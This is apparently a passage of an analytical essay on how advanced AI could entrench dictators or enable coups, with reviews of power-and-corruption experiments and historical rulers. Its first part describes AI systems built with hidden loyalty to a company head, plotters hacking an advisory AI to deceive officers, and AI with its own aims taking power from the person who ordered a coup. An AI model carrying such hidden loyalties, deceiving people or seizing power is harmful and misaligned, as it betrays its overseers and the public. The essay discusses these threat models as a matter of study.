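Davidson and colleagues note that very small forces have carried out coups, including 60 soldiers in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and only ten in Ghana in 1981. They conclude that someone who controlled only part of an automated army might be able to seize a country. But these coups succeeded because the rest of the armed forces did not intervene. A small robot force would also need the rest of the armed forces to stay out, unless it could defeat the human soldiers who opposed it.

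### Taxpayers and the "intelligence curse"

A ruler who no longer feared his soldiers would still need money, and most states get much of theirs by taxing people's work and spending. This gives even a selfish government a reason to keep its people healthy and educated. In the essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that AI could remove this reason.

*The Intelligence Curse* compares AI to oil. Some states that get their income from oil or minerals invest little in their citizens because that income doesn't depend on them, which economists call the resource curse. In the paper's account, companies first stop hiring for entry-level jobs, then lay off people at higher and higher levels. Income comes to depend on land, machines, energy and control over AI, so governments and companies gain nothing by educating people whose work they no longer need. A general strike,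 which has helped to bring down many governments, would do the ruler very little harm.

*By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an earlier essay that became part of the series, stresses that capital includes factories and data centres as well as money. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a common name for AI that can do most work as well as people can.) The essay is mainly about how much reason a society would have to care about people in general, rather than the gap between rich and poor.

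Not all oil states fit the comparison. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. Kuwait and Qatar spend generously on their citizens but give them limited or almost no political power. So a government that gets its income from AI might still treat people well, particularly if its institutions were strong beforehand, but its citizens would have less power to make it do so.

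The intelligence curse is still a forecast. 80,000 Hours points out that better-off people are less likely to rebel as well as more productive, so a ruler might keep buying their goodwill even if he didn't need their labour. Davidson and colleagues estimate that about half of the world's income, some $50 trillion a year, pays for human work. AI companies would have to capture a large share of that before a major government could fund itself from them instead of from its taxpayers.

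### Generals, ministers and heirs

The main danger to most dictators comes from inside their own governments. Svolik found that government insiders removed about two-thirds of the dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. A ruler with advanced AI could have it read every minister's messages, follow every general's movements and look for meetings they had not reported. These officials are much easier to monitor than a whole population, because there are only a few hundred of them and the state already controls their phones, offices and drivers.

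A human security service can threaten the ruler it serves. Gorbachev's KGB chief, for example, joined the plot against him. AI that reported only to the ruler would remove the need for such a powerful subordinate, but someone would still have to build and maintain it, and that person might become a threat instead. Rulers don't publish how they monitor their own ministers, so this part of the argument about AI-assisted dictatorship relies mainly on reasoning about incentives.

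The same incentives could make the change dangerous for the ruler. His allies already have reason to doubt that he will keep sharing power with them, and seeing him buy machines that can do their jobs gives them more. It also gives them good reason to remove him while they still command human troops. Davidson and colleagues expect that a successful coup leader could eventually replace even his closest supporters with AI. Supporters who foresaw this might refuse to help with the coup.

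Even a dictator who survives his allies will eventually die, which leaves the problem of succession that Caplan described. 80,000 Hours notes that Caplan included drugs or treatments that greatly extend a leader's life among the technologies that might solve it. AI might make a longer life unnecessary, because a ruler could leave behind systems that continue to enforce his wishes, monitor his successor and refuse any order to relax enforcement.

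### Could such a regime last indefinitely?

Lock-in means a political order so secure that it can persist indefinitely. The Cold Takes blog post *Weak point in “most important century”* calls lock-in one of the weakest points in the blog's argument that this century could shape the very long-term future. The post describes the blog's earlier treatment of the idea as "pretty hand-wavy" and says that it relied partly on informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel. Riedel later developed the case with Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman in *AGI and Lock-in*.

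Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that advanced AI would remove most of the reasons why past institutions changed. Leaders died and their successors wanted different things, officials gradually reinterpreted the rules, and records disappeared. A computer can keep many copies of the same information and compare them to correct errors. AI systems with a founder's aims would not age, and other AI systems could compare them with stored originals to see whether their aims had changed. If something happened that the founder had not foreseen, the institution could run a stored copy of the original AI and ask what it would have decided. An institution staffed by such systems might pursue the same aims for millions of years, as long as nobody outside it was strong enough to intervene.

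This claim is about what is technically possible, and it depends on several assumptions. AI must be able to do nearly all the work of running and defending a state. Its makers must be able to give it a particular set of aims and confirm that it has them, which nobody can yet do reliably. The ruler must also be willing to fix his aims permanently, although he might prefer to stay free to change his mind.

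The assumption about outsiders is political. Davidson and colleagues accept that other countries could prevent lock-in if a coup leader controlled only one state. But they add that states might sign treaties not to interfere with one another and use AI to make those treaties permanent. Several dictatorships could then last side by side without any of them ruling the world.

### AI-enabled coups

Most of these arguments concern dictators who already hold power. Davidson and colleagues also ask who might use AI to become one, and their main suspects are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects, including those in democracies. They name three things that would make such a coup more likely:

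- **Open loyalty to one leader.** A government or company replaces its staff with AI systems that put one person's orders above the law.
- **Hidden loyalty.** AI systems appear to serve an institution but secretly serve someone else, such as the head of the company that built them.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people keep for themselves the AI that is best at strategy, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons.

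Each can lead to the others. For example, a company head with a workforce of openly loyal AI systems could have them build systems with hidden loyalties, because no human employee would be there to object.

Coups are very rare in established democracies, even though more than 200 succeeded worldwide between 1950 and 2010. Davidson and colleagues attribute this to soldiers being loyal to democratic institutions and expecting other soldiers to be loyal too. A constitution therefore depends on thousands of people who would refuse to help overthrow it, and automation could replace such people in a democratic army as well as in a dictator's.

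Leaders in democracies would also have respectable reasons to ask for control. A president is often the formal commander of the armed forces, so he can plausibly insist that military AI should obey him. A chief executive decides how his company uses its AI systems, often months before the public sees them. Democracies also matter to this argument because the United States led AI development when Davidson and colleagues wrote, and they thought that whoever seized power in the leading country might be able to dominate the rest of the world.

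Davidson and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional story about Nathan Reeves, who runs a single American AI project on the government's behalf. Reeves does not set out to become a dictator, but he fears that the Pentagon will turn his technology into weapons, so he makes future systems secretly loyal to himself. When the president later tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House and takes over, promising more rational government. Davidson and colleagues make no claim about how many people would act this way, but the possible motives they list include the belief that seizing power is necessary to prevent a catastrophe, as well as ideology and personal ambition.

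AI might make a coup possible even without robots. Davidson and colleagues describe a head of state who uses AI systems unavailable to anyone else to win elections, watch opponents and find legal grounds to prosecute them, until he is strong enough to dissolve the legislature. In another of their stories, most officers take advice from the same AI system. Plotters hack it and use it to tell everyone that the coup has already succeeded and has broad support. The officers give up because each believes the others have.

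Much depends on how far one group can get ahead of the others. Davidson and colleagues expect rising costs to reduce the number of leading AI projects, but also report that the computing power needed to train a model of a given quality was falling about threefold each year. Less wealthy groups could therefore often match the leaders' results within a year or two. That would be a strong safeguard if AI kept improving at its recent pace. But if AI took over AI research, a short lead could become a very large one. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that software advances alone would then produce three years' worth of progress in the first four months.

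### Reasons for doubt

All of these scenarios require AI that works reliably without people to correct it. Davidson and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that the dangers they described depended on much more advanced systems than existed then. They also expect AI to have less information than people do about the situation it is in, which makes it easier to fool. A ruler might trick an AI system into treating a coup as legal, but his enemies could equally fool his robot guards with a false report that he had resigned. Predictions about individual citizens' loyalty would still produce false alarms.

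Most authoritarian regimes, including those of Russia and North Korea, can't make the most advanced chips. If one of them replaced its police with AI, it would depend on foreign suppliers instead of its own citizens, and those suppliers could stop selling to it or tamper with what they sold. China is better placed because it has its own chip industry and AI companies. Chips that a regime already owns will keep working for years after a supplier cuts it off, so export controls would do more to slow the regime than to weaken it immediately.

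Foreign rivals can check a dictator by showing his people a better alternative, sheltering his opponents or defeating him in war. But rivalry can also lead both him and the democracies opposing him to automate faster. Davidson and colleagues think armies will be cautious about autonomous weapons in peacetime but may rush to deploy them if they fear losing a war.

A suspicious ruler might refuse to depend on machines he doesn't understand. He can threaten a general's family or buy his loyalty, but neither works on software. The engineers who built his AI guards might have made them secretly loyal to someone else, and if outsiders can't detect a hidden loyalty, he probably can't either. The AI might also have aims of its own. Davidson and colleagues warn that a coup carried out with such AI could succeed briefly before the AI took power from the person who ordered it. These risks could keep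 some rulers from automating their security forces, although a ruler who expected his generals to overthrow him next month might accept them.

Even willing governments can take many years to adopt new technology, as the slow upgrade of Russia's and China's cameras shows. Forecasts about AI also vary widely. 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could perform every human task by 2047, but put the date at 2116 when asked about automating every occupation. The two questions sound almost the same, so neither date deserves much weight. A ruler could come to need his people much less before AI reaches either milestone, by automating a single loyal regiment and the office that reads his ministers' mail.

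## Does power corrupt people who began well? What experiments show

If advanced AI left few people able to refuse a leader's orders, much would depend on whether he stayed well-meaning. Acton thought that power makes people worse and that bad people tend to get it. These effects are hard to tell apart by studying only people already in power.

Random assignment can separate the effects of power from differences in who seeks it. If a researcher tosses a coin to decide who gets power, the two groups will be alike beforehand, apart from chance differences. If they then behave differently, the researcher can attribute this to the power. Such an experiment shows what power does to its participants, but not what kind of people seek power outside it.

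### A game with real money

In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues gave business students at a Swiss university control over one another's pay. They defined a leader's power by how many people he controls and how many choices he has about what to do to them.

In Study 1, the researchers randomly appointed 162 students from among 478 participants as leaders. Each leader had either one follower or three, and either three or four ways to divide the money. Followers had no say and sat in the same room as the leaders, who did not know which people were their followers. The table shows the payments in points, with 100 points worth $5.60.

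| Option | Leader | One follower | Group total | Each of three followers | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 220 | 190 | 410 | 190 | 790 |
| Prosocial | 210 | 210 | 420 | 210 | 840 |
| Antisocial | 270 | 130 | 400 | 170 | 780 |
| Very antisocial (only with four options) | 370 | 10 | 380 | 130 | 760 |

The students did not see the words "prosocial" and "antisocial". The researchers called the last two options antisocial because they make the leader richer and the group as a whole poorer. For every 5 points the leader gains over the default, the followers together lose 6.

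An estimated 39% of leaders with one follower and three options made an antisocial choice. The estimate was 61% for leaders with three followers, 59% for leaders with a fourth option, and 78% for leaders with both.

This result supports Acton, but the leaders with more power also had a different set of options. They had a fourth option that let them gain an extra $8.40 instead of $2.80, so some may have resisted the small temptation and given in to the large one. The fourth option was also a second antisocial one, so a leader choosing at random would make an antisocial choice half the time instead of a third of the time.

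The loss was divided among the followers, so when a leader took 50 extra points, a single follower lost 60 but three followers lost only 20 each. Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge that leaders with more followers may have felt they were doing less harm. They reply that politicians who steal public money also take very little from each taxpayer. That is true, and it suggests one reason why power over many people is dangerous. But if leaders took more because each follower lost less, their behavior could have worsened without any change in their character.

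### Breaking a rule they had agreed to

In Study 2, with 240 students, the researchers added an explicit norm. Before assigning roles, they asked everyone what a responsible leader should choose. About 81% said the default, 16% the prosocial option and 3% the antisocial one. The researchers announced these results, so every leader knew what the others expected, and nearly all had endorsed it themselves.

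The 168 leaders then made 15 decisions each, in three stages of five. All of them started with one follower and three options. The researchers picked 72 leaders at random to receive two more followers in Stage 2 and a very antisocial option in Stage 3. The other 96 kept one follower and the same three options throughout. Leaders earned an average of $59, a substantial amount for students.

Among leaders who had rejected the antisocial option in the poll, only 19% of those with extra power avoided it throughout Stages 2 and 3, compared with 47% of those without. This gap somewhat exaggerates the effect of power, because the leaders who later received more power happened by chance to be a little more antisocial already in Stage 1. Changes between stages are better evidence. The table gives the estimated share of leaders who made an antisocial choice in all five rounds of a stage, or in none.

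| Leaders | Antisocial choices | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Received more power | All five rounds | 20% | 25% | 39% |
| Received more power | None | 40% | 34% | 22% |
| Did not | All five rounds | 14% | 13% | 15% |
| Did not | None | 50% | 51% | 49% |

Leaders without extra power hardly changed. Those who gained power behaved worse, but mostly in Stage 3, when they could also make much more money. The change in Stage 2, when they gained only followers, narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

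The students had completed a personality questionnaire several weeks earlier that included a measure of honesty. Leaders who scored high on honesty made fewer antisocial choices at the start. But once leaders gained power, the honest ones got worse at about the same rate as the others. Bendahan and colleagues conclude that honesty did not protect them. Only 72 leaders gained power, however, so the study could have missed a modest protective effect. Power had a larger effect on leaders with high testosterone, measured in saliva.

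These results suggest that choosing honest leaders would help at first, but that their early conduct would be a poor guide to what they might do with more power.

### Why someone might break her own rule

Bendahan and colleagues explain this behaviour as a trade-off between money and discomfort. Let x be the amount a leader takes and n the most that the norm allows. Each unit she takes brings her a gain of l. Each unit beyond the norm also has a psychological cost, c, because she knows she is breaking the rule. If L is the amount she starts with, her overall satisfaction U is:

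U = L + l × x − c × max(x − n, 0)

The last term is zero until she passes the norm. After that, each unit she takes adds l to her satisfaction and subtracts c, so she will keep taking more if l is greater than c. By assumption, c falls as her power grows.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Each unit is worth 5 to the leader, the norm allows her 2 units, and the most she can take is 6. Breaking the norm costs her 7 per unit when she has little power and 3 per unit when she has a lot. Leaving out L, which does not affect her choice, her satisfaction is:

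- **Low power:** 5 × 2 = 10 if she stops at the norm, but (5 × 6) − (7 × 4) = 2 if she takes everything. She stops at the norm.
- **High power:** still 10 if she stops at the norm, but (5 × 6) − (3 × 4) = 18 if she takes everything. She takes everything.

In this example, she breaks the rules as much as she can because each unit of rule-breaking has the same downside for her. If the downside grew with each unit, she might stop partway.

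In this model, the leader breaks the rule because power makes her mind breaking it less. She need not become greedier or forget the rule. An outside penalty could offset this. A fine of 3 per unit would raise her cost under high power from 3 to 6, more than the gain of 5, so she would stop at the norm again.

The experiments did not measure discomfort, so they cannot show that power reduced it. Leaders may instead feel a fixed amount of guilt for breaking a rule, however much they take. If avoiding that guilt is worth 100 points to a leader, she will refuse an extra 50 points but accept an extra 150. This would also explain why behaviour got worse mainly in Stage 3, even if power did not change how anyone felt.

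### A second test of the game

In *Does power corrupt the mind?*, Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues (2019) ran the game from Study 1 with business students at another European university and analysed the choices of 149 leaders. Leaders answered questions about three moral dilemmas after learning how much power they had but before dividing the money. One dilemma was whether a doctor should give an overdose of painkillers to a patient in pain. Leaders scored higher if they gave more weight to principles such as justice and the common good, rather than to self-interest, approval or existing rules.

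The table compares the shares of leaders who made an antisocial choice. The Swiss figures are estimates from a statistical model, and the later ones are simple percentages.

| Followers and options | Bendahan and colleagues | Giurge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One follower, three options | 39% | 24% |
| Three followers, three options | 61% | 26% |
| One follower, four options | 59% | 53% |
| Three followers, four options | 78% | 47% |

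The Swiss result was only partly replicated. A fourth option led to more antisocial choices, but extra followers made no clear difference. The effect that replicated was the one more easily explained by the larger reward.

Even this effect was fragile. The researchers had excluded some leaders because their groups were too small to keep them anonymous. When they added these leaders back, the effect of the fourth option was no longer statistically significant. Giurge and colleagues suggest that leaders may be less selfish when they can tell who their followers are.

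Having more followers did seem to affect how leaders thought about the dilemmas, even though the dilemmas had nothing to do with the game. It lowered their moral reasoning scores by nearly 7 points, from an average of about 39 out of 100. Giurge and colleagues also found some evidence that weaker moral reasoning led to more selfish choices, but they describe it as only suggestive.

### Kipnis and the supervisors

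In 1972 David Kipnis had 28 business students supervise workers in a simulated company. Half could use powers such as raising or cutting pay and transferring workers, while the others could only persuade. Supervisors with these powers relied on persuasion in only 16% of their 198 attempts to influence a worker, according to MacLellan (2013), *Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"*.

A supervisor who can offer a raise has an obvious reason to use it, so that figure does not show corruption. Kipnis's other findings are more worrying. Supervisors with power gave their workers lower ratings and were more likely to attribute the workers' effort to outside pressures such as pay. Only 35% of these supervisors wanted to meet their worker for a drink, compared with 79% of those without power. A leader who believes that people work only because he makes them may see little reason to ask what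 they think.

MacLellan found no published replication of this experiment, so he ran a small one for his undergraduate thesis. Seven students acting as supervisors emailed workers they did not know were fictitious. He counted just two uses of power in 28 attempts and found no clear difference in how supervisors rated their workers. But he counted only threats of punishment, and every supervisor who could offer raises did so. Kipnis's supervisors could also offer raises, so the two results are not comparable, and seven people are too few to settle the matter anyway.

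### Does power bring out good character?

Some studies suggest that power makes good people better. In *Does power corrupt or enable?*, DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues (2012) used a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment to study moral identity, which is how important being moral is to someone's sense of self. When people felt powerful, those with a weak moral identity were more likely to act selfishly, but those with a strong one were less likely to. The researchers think this is because feeling powerful made the second group more aware of the moral side of a decision.

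An earlier experiment by Chen, Lee-Chai and Bargh (2001), which MacLellan describes, had a similar result. Students divided tasks between themselves and people who were absent. Those who tended to treat relationships as exchanges gave more of the work to the others, while those who tended to feel responsible for other people took on more themselves.

These findings seem to conflict with the Swiss result on honesty, but the studies measured different traits. A person who scores as honest on a questionnaire may not think of being moral as central to who he is. The studies also differed in the kind of power they examined. DeCelles and colleagues studied how much power people felt they had, while Bendahan and colleagues changed how much power leaders actually had.

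Even if moral identity does protect people, it would be hard to use when choosing a leader, because candidates for high office have much more reason to exaggerate their principles than students in an experiment do.

A strong moral identity also might not stop people from doing wrong for a cause they believe in, which is the failure Acton feared most. The Swiss game and its repetition did not test this, because leaders could break the rule only by taking more money for themselves.

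Giurge and colleagues cite an experiment by Wiltermuth and Flynn (2013) in which people who recalled having power judged other people's wrongdoing with more certainty. Bendahan and colleagues cite experiments in which powerful people were more overconfident and ignored advice. A well-meaning leader with these habits could do serious harm without noticing. But Giurge and colleagues also cite a study by Dubois and colleagues (2015) in which power made people more willing to lie for their own benefit but less willing to lie for someone else's.

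### Studies that gave nobody any power

Many experiments on power use a recall task. The researcher asks some participants to write about a time when they had power over another person and others to write about a time when someone had power over them, then compares how the two groups behave. The task is quick and cheap, but participants only remember having power and are not given any.

Recall tasks may also produce what psychologists call a demand effect. A participant who has just described being in charge may guess that the study is about power and behave as he thinks a powerful person would. This is a particular problem here because many people already expect the powerful to behave badly, a belief that *Exploring Negative Beliefs About Power* examined in four studies with 2,744 participants. Giurge and colleagues make the same criticism of experiments that tell participants to play a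 manager or a subordinate. The money games avoid much of this problem because leaders see only their own options and do not know that others have more or less power.

Some well-known findings about power have also failed to replicate. In 2006, Adam Galinsky and colleagues asked people to draw the letter E on their foreheads. Those who had recalled being powerful were more likely to draw it from their own perspective, so that it looked backwards to anyone facing them. This seemed to show that power makes people worse at seeing another person's point of view. Many Labs 3, a project that repeated ten psychology experiments at about 20 universities, found no such effect in 2016.

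Other early results were very imprecise. In one small experiment, people who were made to feel powerful putted golf balls better by 0.71 standard deviations. The confidence interval ran from 0.03 to 1.38, so the true effect could have been very large or close to zero.

Evidence about wealth has changed too. Bendahan and colleagues cite a 2012 study that linked high social class with unethical behaviour. A later analysis of studies from 1968 to 2024 found a slight link in the opposite direction, according to PsyPost's *Wealthier people are slightly more prosocial according to large meta analysis*. Wealth is not the same as power over others, so both results are weak evidence about leaders.

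Fraud has damaged trust in the field as well. Diederik Stapel, a Dutch social psychologist who had co-written several papers on power and morality, admitted in 2011 that he had invented data. Investigators found fraud in 55 of his publications but no evidence that his co-authors had taken part. Giurge and colleagues cite a 2009 paper on power and moral thinking by Joris Lammers and Stapel. The data in a paper Stapel co-wrote may be sound, but his involvement is a good reason to rely on independent work instead.

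### What the newest reviews found

The largest meta-analysis on this subject is *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025), led by Tyler Sabey of Arizona State University. It estimated average effects by combining 1,712 results from 813 groups of participants, 269,534 people in all. It tested a 2003 theory that predicts power makes people pay more attention to rewards and act more freely, while lack of power makes them more alert to threats and more cautious.

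The results supported the theory. Power affected behaviour mainly through people's emotions, and it encouraged boldness more than powerlessness encouraged caution. W. P. Carey School of Business' *Why power makes people bolder* (2026) lists both good and bad effects of power, including helping others, speaking up, aggression, risky decisions and sexual harassment. Sabey told the school that "power is like caffeine", because it strengthens what is already there. If he is right, who gets power matters a great deal, but his analysis does not show that good people can be trusted with it.

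*The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) combined 106 results from 14,871 people and found that a temporary sense of power had no significant overall effect on how likely people were to help others. Experiments that gave people roles or resources did not differ significantly from those that used recall and similar tasks. Demand effects could have distorted both kinds of study, so this result does not show that recall tasks are reliable.

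The effect of power depended on whether other people could see what participants did. When they could, the powerful were much more helpful than the powerless, by 0.75 standard deviations. When they could not, the powerful were less helpful by 0.37 standard deviations, though this difference could have been due to chance. This suggests that the kindness of powerful people may depend partly on having an audience.

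The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Only ten results involved visible behaviour, and four of those seem to come from just two experiments, each listed once as unpublished and once as published, with identical numbers of participants and shares of women. More than a dozen results in the list of studies also have a negative sign but an entirely positive margin of error. If these mistakes affected the calculations, the averages could be wrong.

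Newer research has not settled the question. *Elevated Power Promotes Prosocial Behavior More Than Elevated Status* (2025) found that gaining power did more than gaining status to encourage helpful acts that don't improve the helper's own status.

In *The behavioral theory of approach-inhibition of power*, Wei and Jiao (2025) combined 261 results and separated the power people had from the power they felt. Feeling powerful explained behaviour better than having power did. Actual power made people bolder when it made them feel powerful, but it also directly made them more cautious. Someone who runs a leading AI company but constantly fears that rivals will overtake it may therefore behave differently from a student who has just been told he is in charge.

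### From a laboratory to a government

The money games are the best evidence that power itself can change behaviour, but they gave people far less power than the kind that worries people about AI. The students were about 21, and the most any leader earned in Study 2 was $98. It is hard to know how they would behave with a country at stake. A larger prize might tempt more people, but it could also make them take their responsibilities more seriously.

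Business students may also be unusually selfish. MacLellan describes an experiment by Cadsby and Maynes in which participants could put tokens into a shared pot that paid everyone a bonus if it reached a target. Nurses were much more willing to contribute than business and economics students. Studying economics may encourage self-interest, or self-interested people may choose to study it, so here too it is hard to separate change from selection.

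The games also left out most of what restrains leaders in real life. Followers could not complain, leave or vote their leader out, and nobody could punish the leader. Bendahan and colleagues suggest adding a chance of being caught and heavily fined. Without such a test, the games show how some people behave when unchecked, but not how strong a check would have to be to stop them.

The experiments' most important limitation may be that they were short. Study 1 took about 15 minutes, whereas a ruler may hold power for decades, surrounded by people who depend on his favour. He might get used to breaking rules, or experience might make him wiser. Leaders in the experiments also knew that their power would soon end, and they could not use it to get more. Researchers cannot randomly assign people to rule countries for decades, so evidence about long rule has to come from real rulers. Those rulers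 sought, inherited or seized power, which makes it much harder to tell what power did to them.

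## What does history show about rulers with few checks?

*Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001) assumes that all leaders want to stay in office, and that their conduct depends on how many people they must satisfy to do so. On this view, a kind ruler and a cruel one who need the same supporters will govern in much the same way.

### Paying a few supporters or serving many

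This approach is called selectorate theory. The selectorate is everyone who has some chance of joining the winning coalition, the group whose support a ruler must keep. In a democracy, or a dictatorship with rigged elections, it includes nearly every adult citizen, but it can also be tiny. When Richard I of England died in 1199, only 197 barons and the pope had a say in who would succeed him.

A ruler can reward his supporters with private goods, such as cash and permission to take bribes, or with public goods, which everyone enjoys. Suppose he rules a million people and has $100 million to spend. He can divide the money among his supporters or build a water system worth $300 to each resident.

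| Supporters he needs | Cash for each supporter | Value of clean water to each supporter |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $100,000 | $300 |
| 100,000 | $1,000 | $300 |
| 500,000 | $200 | $300 |

The water system costs $100 million and is worth $300 million to the country. But a ruler who needs only 1,000 supporters would lose them to any rival who offered them cash instead, while one who needs 500,000 will build the system even if he doesn't care about the public.

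The size of the selectorate, the pool of people from which a ruler can draw supporters, affects their loyalty. If a rival will need 1,000 supporters and can pick them from 500,000 people, someone who defects to him has about a 1 in 500 chance of keeping a place among the supporters. In a democracy the chance is closer to 1 in 2. A dictator's supporters therefore have more to lose by switching sides, so he can pay them less than a rival might promise and keep the rest of the budget for himself.

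An autocrat could also spend the money on good works. Bueno de Mesquita (2007), in *Leopold II and the Selectorate*, names Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore and Deng Xiaoping of China as autocrats who did. But he thinks such autocrats are rare and that most of them have bad ideas about how to help. He thinks Mao sincerely wanted to improve the lives of the poor, but Mao's Great Leap Forward caused enormous suffering.

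The 2001 study compared 176 of the most democratic leaders since 1952 with 179 of the most autocratic. Average income grew by about 3% a year under the democrats and 1.8% under the autocrats. Bad policy also seemed to help some rulers stay in power. Leaders with small coalitions had a 10% chance of lasting 19 years if their countries had thriving black markets, which suggest private favours. If they delivered peace and fast growth, they had the same chance of lasting only 13.5 years. For leaders with large coalitions, the equivalent figures were 8 years with black markets and 12.5 with peace and growth. Cause and effect could run the other way, though, because a dictator who already feels safe can let the economy decline.

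Clarke and Stone (2006), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, found a serious statistical error in a book by Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors. The team had tried to separate the effects of coalition size, the number of supporters a leader needs, from those of democracy in general, but their method attributed every shared effect to coalition size. When Clarke and Stone corrected this, larger coalitions went with lower public spending instead of higher, and most of the other main results disappeared or weakened. In a 2008 reply, Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors accepted the criticism but argued from new tests that coalition size still predicts what governments provide. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *A new indicator of coalition size*, have since replaced the original measure, which they had always called crude. People do tend to live better under democracy, but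 it is less clear how much of this comes from coalition size and how much from courts and newspapers.

### One king in two countries

Leopold II was king of the Belgians from 1865 to 1909 and the personal owner of the Congo Free State from 1885 to 1908. Bueno de Mesquita treats this as a natural experiment because one man ruled both countries at the same time.

In Belgium, Leopold had to work with a parliament and a cabinet. He backed a large public works programme in 1886 and an 1889 law that barred children under 12 from employment. In the Congo he depended mainly on the Force Publique, an army of fewer than 20,000 men, mostly African, under about 400 European officers. Its men earned low wages plus commissions on the rubber they brought in. They beat, mutilated and killed villagers who missed their quotas, and cut off hands to prove how many supposed rebels they had shot. Estimates of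 the fall in the Congo's population run from 1.2 million to 10 million. Disease was the main direct cause, but hunger, flight and forced labour made the epidemics far worse.

Belgium and the Congo differed in much more than the limits on their ruler. Leopold never visited the Congo, so he did not have to see what his agents did. Racism is another obvious explanation, but Bueno de Mesquita points out that Mobutu Sese Seko, a Congolese who ruled the same country from 1965 to 1997, also stole from it and killed many of its people. Mobutu's record shows that a small coalition can produce terrible government without racism. Racism may still have made a difference under Leopold, who ruled when many Europeans thought Africans had no claim to equal treatment.

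Belgium is also a doubtful example of a large coalition. At first only 137,000 of its nearly six million people could vote, and none of them could vote the king out. Workers won the vote for all men in 1893 after a general strike, so Leopold doesn't deserve all the credit for the reforms of his reign.

Money also contributed to the violence in Leopold's Congo. Lowes and Montero's *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule* describes how the invention of the pneumatic tyre around 1890 created a huge demand for rubber. In 1891 and 1892, Leopold declared all the Congo's land and raw materials state property, and he gave private companies the right to exploit large areas. The worst violence came after that. He had needed just as few supporters in the poorer years before the boom, so his small coalition can't by itself explain the change, but it meant that nobody in the Congo could stop him once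 cruelty became profitable.

The companies also changed who held power in the villages. Agents killed chiefs who would not enforce the rubber quotas and replaced them with outsiders who would. Traces of this selection remain. More than a century later, Lowes and Montero found that chiefs inside two former rubber concessions were 35 percentage points less likely to have been elected than chiefs just outside. People inside were also poorer, less healthy and less educated.

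Leopold probably never meant well, so he is a poor example of power corrupting a good man. He won other governments' consent by promising to end the slave trade, but he had already written privately in 1877 of wanting a slice of "this magnificent African cake". In a discussion of *Building Blocks of Politics*, an online introduction to selectorate theory, one reader suggested that he was a cruel man who behaved himself at home. If so, he behaved better in Belgium because its constitution restrained him.

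A democratic constitution does not protect the people a country rules abroad. *The 'Leopold II' concession system exported to French Congo* describes a company near Bangui whose first agents had come from Leopold's own estate in the Congo. France had elections and a free press, but the Congolese had no vote. In 1905 Paris newspapers revealed that a French official had blown up a prisoner with dynamite. The colonial ministry had known for months and kept the report secret. The press forced an inquiry, and a foreign campaign helped make Leopold give up the Congo in 1908, but in both cases the abuse had gone on for years before people the rulers could not silence brought help.

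### Liberators who stayed

Leaders who risked their lives for other people's freedom are a better test of whether power corrupts. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues observed in 2001 that most African independence movements that set up democracies soon switched to rigged elections. They listed South Africa and Zimbabwe as exceptions because the liberators there had been forced to share power with their enemies, though Zimbabwe was already a bad example by then.

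Robert Mugabe spent about ten years in detention under Rhodesia's white minority government. When he won power in 1980, he included white ministers in his cabinet and expanded schools and clinics. But by 1983 his army was killing civilians in the region that supported his main rival, Joshua Nkomo. Perhaps 20,000 people died. Mugabe had held office for less than three years when the killings began, so long tenure cannot have caused them. In 1976 he had said that votes must go together with guns, which suggests the war had brought forward a leader willing to use force. He also had real enemies, including armed dissidents and South African saboteurs, though this does not excuse the killing of villagers.

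Fear of losing office explains more of what Mugabe did later. In 2000 voters rejected a constitution he had proposed, which seems to have surprised his party. He then encouraged the seizure of white-owned farms, and his supporters attacked the opposition. War veterans on his own side had also put pressure on him, protesting in 1997 until he promised them large payments that the government could not afford. According to a July 2008 *Washington Post* account, he was ready to concede after losing the first round of that year's presidential election, but the head of the army told him that the decision was not his alone. The violence that followed drove his opponent out of the race. If the account is right, Mugabe's winning coalition kept him in power partly to protect itself. The army removed him in 2017.

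Daniel Ortega helped lead the Sandinista revolution, which overthrew a family dictatorship in Nicaragua in 1979. He left office after losing an election in 1990. Most polls had shown him well ahead, probably because many voters hid their views from interviewers, and this apparent lead may have persuaded him to risk a fair vote. Losing was also easier to accept because his brother remained head of the army. Ortega later returned to power and refused to give it up.

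Ortega returned to the presidency in 2007. Friendly judges set aside a ban on his re-election, and the legislature abolished term limits in 2014. More than 300 people died during protests in 2018, most of them killed by police and armed government supporters. Before the 2021 election, police jailed seven people who had hoped to run against him. His character may have changed since 1990, but losing power had probably also become more dangerous for him, since after 2018 a new government might have put him on trial.

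Yoweri Museveni took power in Uganda in 1986 after a guerrilla war, and blamed Africa's troubles on leaders who stayed too long. The legislature removed presidential term limits in 2005 and the age limit in 2017, and by January 2026 he had ruled for 40 years. He later said he had meant leaders who stayed without winning elections, and he may have believed it. A well-meaning ruler can abandon a limit without feeling that he has abandoned his principles, particularly when everyone around him owes their job to him.

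It is hard to tell from outside whether these three men's characters changed. Fear, pressure from allies and bad information could each explain much of the same conduct, and the laboratory studies of power cover too short a period to show which explanation is right.

### How often leaders stay

Three famous cases are weak evidence of how common such behaviour is. The legal scholar Mila Versteeg and colleagues studied presidents worldwide who had reached their term limits since 2000. About a third tried to stay in power, none by openly ignoring the constitution. Most tried to amend it, while others had judges reinterpret it or put a loyal successor in the job. Public resistance was the usual reason attempts failed, and courts rarely stopped a determined president.

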